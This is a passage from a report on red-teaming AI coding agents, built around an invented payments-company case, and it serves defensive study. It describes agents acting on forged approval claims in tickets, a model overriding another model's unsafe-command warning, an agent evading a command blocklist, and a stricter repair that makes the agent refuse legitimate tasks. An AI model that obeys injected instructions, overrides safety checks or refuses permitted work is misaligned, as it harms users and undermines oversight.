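| Isolation | Damage to other machines and data | Harm carried out in the agent's approved output |

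Removing a privilege is the most dependable of these, because it works even when the model is completely fooled. If the payments agent has no deployment token, it can't use one, whatever instructions a ticket contains. The company could give the token to a separate program that releases code only after finding an engineer's recorded approval. It could also let the agent read the project's tests but require an engineer to change them.

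Separation is harder for a coding agent. The company could have a model without tools read each ticket and fill in a form with fixed choices, such as the affected page and the type of fault. The agent would see only the form. A free-text box would let the stranger's words through again, but without one the agent may not have enough information to fix an unusual fault. The agent also has to read code and error messages, which can contain hostile text too.

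The safety of an approval step depends on who or what approves the commands. In the AI Now demonstration, the agents themselves decided which commands were safe, and the attack exploited that judgement. Xie and colleagues found a different weakness in an earlier release of Claude Code. A second model, which was given only the command, correctly flagged it as unsafe, but the main model treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command anyway. A safety check should be able to block a command, and the agent should not be able to override it.

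Fixed rules are more predictable than a model's judgement, but a list of forbidden commands is easy to get around. OpenCodeInterpreter blocked some common ways of deleting a file, but RedCodeAgent succeeded with a less common one. A list of permitted commands is safer because anything unfamiliar needs approval. The list has to be narrow, because an agent allowed to run any script in a project can run a malicious one.

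Isolation would have limited the damage in the AI Now demonstration, since the attacker's program would have reached only a disposable machine. It did not stop the attack in NVIDIA's simulation, where Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access, because the harmful delay was part of the code Codex was supposed to deliver.

Programs that scan for hostile text can supplement these safeguards, but their results so far are mixed. Guo and colleagues tested two filters against RedCodeAgent, whose success rate stayed at 72.5 per cent with one and fell to 71.1 per cent with the other. Two scanners that inspect tools flagged Xie and colleagues' attack on all six agents, but the researchers hadn't tried to hide it, and an attacker who knew about the scanners might evade them.

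It would be sensible for the payments company to remove the deployment token first, then move the agent to a disposable machine with made-up customer records. Those two changes would prevent an unapproved release and a leak of real records even if an attacker took full control of the agent through a ticket. They would not prevent the agent from weakening a permission check in a pull request, so the company would still need security tests and an engineer who reads the code.

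## Fixing the findings and judging the report

Finding a failure makes a system safer only if someone fixes it. In the invented test described earlier, the payments agent released code without approval in 18 of 120 runs. The company has to find out why, make a change, and check that the change worked without making the agent useless for ordinary tasks. Readers of its report have to judge whether the company did this properly.

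### From a finding to a repair

The team first tries to reproduce the failure. It restores the same model version, prompts and permissions, then runs the ticket many times because the agent's behaviour varies. If the failure never recurs, the team should still keep the finding open. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that engineers can usually reproduce and explain a conventional security flaw, and can easily judge its severity. When a model produces harmful content, testers may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it happened or which other inputs would cause the same result. They may also disagree about whether the content was harmful.

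Next, the team groups failures by cause to remove duplicates. A raw count can greatly exaggerate the number of faults, as it did in Theori's scans. Suppose the team finds from the logs that in 14 of the 18 runs, the ticket contained a false claim that an engineer had approved the release, and the agent acted on it. In the other four, the agent followed an old line in its standing instructions about releasing urgent fixes immediately. The company then has two findings to address from the 18 failures.

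The team rates each finding by harm (how bad the result is and whether anyone can undo it), reach (how many people it affects) and ease (how much access, skill and persistence it takes). Both faults could ship bad code to every customer. The old instruction is easier to trigger, because an honest engineer could do it by marking a ticket as urgent. Some teams score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. But a disaster that only a very skilled attacker could cause (5 × 5 × 1) then gets the same score as a nuisance that anyone could cause (1 × 5 × 5). A separate rule for irreversible harm avoids this.

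The cause helps the team decide whether to change the model, the harness or the way people work. The old instruction is easy to delete, and a regular review of the instruction file might catch the next one. For the false claims, the company could use a more sceptical model, have a program check the approval record, or stop letting the agent release code. It may need more than one repair. When Microsoft's red team found the outdated video-processing component, the product's developers updated it and moved it to an environment that couldn't reach network resources. The update removed the known fault, and the isolation should limit the damage from similar ones.

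The team keeps each case as a regression test and reruns it after every change to see whether the fault has returned. It should also keep a harmless version, here a ticket with a genuine approval. Then it searches for variants, such as the same false claim in a code comment or a claim that someone has approved a higher refund limit. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is "performative" unless an organisation tracks findings, repairs them and checks the repairs for new problems.

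### Retesting the payments agent

Suppose the company tries the easiest repair first. It deletes the old line and tells the agent to refuse any release unless the agent is certain an engineer has approved it. The team then writes 120 new tickets of the same kinds as before and gives the agent 200 legitimate tasks as well. The results of these tests are invented.

| | Before | After | Change, with 95% interval |
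|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved releases in 120 runs | 18 (15.0%) | 4 (3.3%) | Down 11.7 points (about 4.5 to 18.8) |
| Refusals of 200 legitimate tasks | 3 (1.5%) | 17 (8.5%) | Up 7.0 points (about 2.8 to 11.2) |

Neither interval includes zero, so the repair probably reduced unapproved releases and also made the agent refuse more legitimate work. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how often the agent receives each kind of task. If it receives 1,000 legitimate tasks and five of the dangerous tickets each month, the repair prevents about 0.6 unapproved releases and causes 70 extra refusals, or about 120 refusals for each release prevented. If each refusal takes an engineer 15 minutes to handle, preventing one release takes 30 hours of work, which would be worthwhile if the release might have paid thousands of customers twice. But engineers who are often refused have a reason to work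 around the new rule.

Feffer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which attempts to make models safer led them to refuse harmless requests, such as one about buying a can of Coke. Xu and colleagues still found wrongful refusals in 2025 when they tested defences for coding assistants.

The company still shouldn't release this version. If each dangerous ticket has a 3.3 per cent chance of success, an outsider who files 20 has about a 49 per cent chance of getting code released. The true success rate could plausibly be as high as 8 per cent. Company policy requires an engineer to approve every release, so even a much lower rate would be hard to accept when a better repair is available.

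The refusals suggest what that repair might be. Suppose an engineer really had approved 13 of the 17 refused releases. The agent is then refusing real approvals and accepting false ones because it can't tell them apart. If the company adopts the separate release program suggested earlier, the agent no longer has to make this judgement. The company could then remove the strict instruction, and refusals would probably fall.

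The team would have to test this version too, partly by trying to forge an approval. If no unapproved release gets through and refusals fall, releasing the agent would be reasonable, provided the other serious findings are closed. The team should still count attempted unapproved releases, since an agent that acts on false claims about approvals may act on others.

### Why the old cases prove little

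Suppose the team had retested only the 18 tickets that succeeded the first time. If every ticket in the original test had the same 15 per cent chance of success, about 15 of those 18 would fail on a second run even if nothing had been repaired. They would look fixed only because the team had picked tickets that happened to succeed once. The team could catch this mistake by running the old and new versions of the agent side by side on the same tickets.

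A repair can also fit the old cases too closely. A filter that blocks the phrases in the 18 tickets would pass a test on those tickets but miss the same false claim worded differently.

Real attackers can also adapt to a defence. The tests of GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.6 described earlier both showed that a model can resist every attack in a fixed set and still fail against adaptive or harder ones. A company whose regression tests never change could be misled in the same way. Both tests mainly covered prompt injection, so they don't show how quickly an attacker would get past other kinds of repair, such as removing a permission.

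Bullwinkel and colleagues say the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and the paper suggests that attacking and defending continually may work better than a single round. The final retest of the payments agent should go to people who know how the repair works but didn't design it, and they should have at least as much time as the original testers. The company should report their results separately from the regression tests, because passing those tests shows only that the known attacks no longer work.

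### Reading someone else's report

When a company states that it has red teamed its product, readers learn little about how thorough the testing was. Feffer and colleagues examined six early exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. In two of them, testing continued for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers in others spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Only three exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them.

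They recommend that every report state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met the goals set beforehand, what repairs followed, and what other evaluations the system went through. A reader can use this longer checklist.

| Subject | What the report should state | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The version, harness, permissions and harms tested, and any important omissions | The report names a product but not a version |
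| Access | What the testers could see and change, and which filters were on | The testers had less access than a likely attacker |
| Time | Hours, number of attempts and stopping rule | The report describes the testing as "extensive" but gives no numbers |
| Independence | Who chose and paid the testers, and who could edit their report | The people responsible for the launch approved the findings |
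| Success criteria | The written rule for a failure, and when the team adopted it | The team wrote or changed the rule after seeing results |
| Judge error | How often the judge was wrong on results that people checked | A model marked everything and nobody checked a sample |
| Failures left open | The number and severity, with a person responsible for each | The report lists only failures that the company has fixed |
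| Material withheld | What kind of information is missing, and why | Readers can't tell whether anything is missing |

Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic didn't publish specific findings from its national security tests because it considered them too sensitive. But a company can usually disclose how many serious failures remain open without explaining how to reproduce them. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to identify significant risks the testers knowingly left out, so readers can decide whether the results are relevant to their own use.

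Hiring outsiders is not enough to make red teaming independent. Employees may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so would conflict with their employer's interests. Outside testers may be more willing to recommend it, but they often have no power to block the release themselves. A reader judging the report therefore needs to know who could have stopped the release and what result would have led them to do so.

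### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They base this warning on the vagueness of red teaming and on how developers responded to the six exercises. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers often gave too few details of their repairs for outsiders to tell whether they had dealt with the problems, so red teaming could become a stamp of approval.

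They also surveyed 104 research papers and found that 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that they consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. Developers' public responses to the research were generally muted. In a rare exception, researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT and notified OpenAI, which changed ChatGPT only after they published their paper 90 days later.

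The fact that none of the six models was withheld is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer can reasonably release a model after repairing it. The researchers also found their cases by searching for public reports, and a company that abandons a model may never publish one. In all six cases, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which suggests that the exercise was not only for show.

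Majumdar and colleagues propose that red teams examine seven stages of a product's life, from the first idea to retirement, so that they no longer neglect the wider system. For example, a red team could check whether the training data leaves out some groups, whether engineers can reverse a failed update, and whether backups still contain personal data after the product is retired.

Their position paper has no data showing that broader exercises prevent more harm. They acknowledge that methods from computer security may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. A broader exercise could also worsen the problem Feffer and colleagues complain about, because the more an organisation includes under red teaming, the harder it is to tell what it tested. One solution is to cover the whole system but write a separate threat model and success criterion for each part.

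A search for failures can prove that a failure is possible or estimate its rate. It can often also reveal the cause and show whether testers with a known budget still succeed after a repair. It can't rule out failures that nobody looked for or determine how much risk is acceptable. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisations set the acceptable level of risk before testing and name the person responsible for each repair. This would help outsiders see whether the organisation acted on its results.

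### Pressure on the red team

Ren and colleagues describe why organisations may fail to act on what their testers find. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. In the weather-forecasting case, the defenders could not repair the flaw because it was part of the system's basic design.

Testers also tended to have little authority. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who had to examine disturbing material. At one company, managers gradually shifted the job of checking AI-generated pornography to women, partly because they thought women were less likely to quit.

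Compliance rules can also weaken testing. An engineer at an online retailer said the company didn't want to be the worst in its industry at AI safety, but was content to be the second worst. It expected regulators to pursue only the worst offender and thought being the safest would make its product less attractive to customers.

The researchers recruited their 17 participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The study can't show how common such pressure is in China or elsewhere, but it suggests some precautions. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. This keeps testers from assessing their own work, but it helps only if the product team has to respond. The payments company could have its testers report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch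 date, and require a written reason for leaving any serious finding unresolved.

### Legal duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". This is a risk from highly capable models that could significantly affect the EU market or cause widespread harm to health, safety, rights or society. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold now under review. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

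Under the EU AI Act, providers can follow an approved code of practice, which has a safety and security chapter for models with systemic risk. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Article 55 itself doesn't specify who should do the testing, how many attempts they should make, what counts as a successful attack or which results should prevent a release. Because the code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, it doesn't set a general standard for testing products such as the payments agent.

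In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have similar laws but don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

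The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois Senate, requires large frontier developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risks are those that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.

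The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law that covers this framework and related disclosures. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

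The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", but the Senate's version doesn't define that phrase or name any test the auditor must run. The developer also sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An auditor could therefore approve a company that followed a weak framework, even if nobody attacked the model as part of the audit.

Neither law would normally impose these duties on the payments company, which uses another developer's model. Even fine-tuning that model would make the company a provider under EU law only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer's tests and audits wouldn't cover the company's deployment token or approval records, so the company would have to test those itself.
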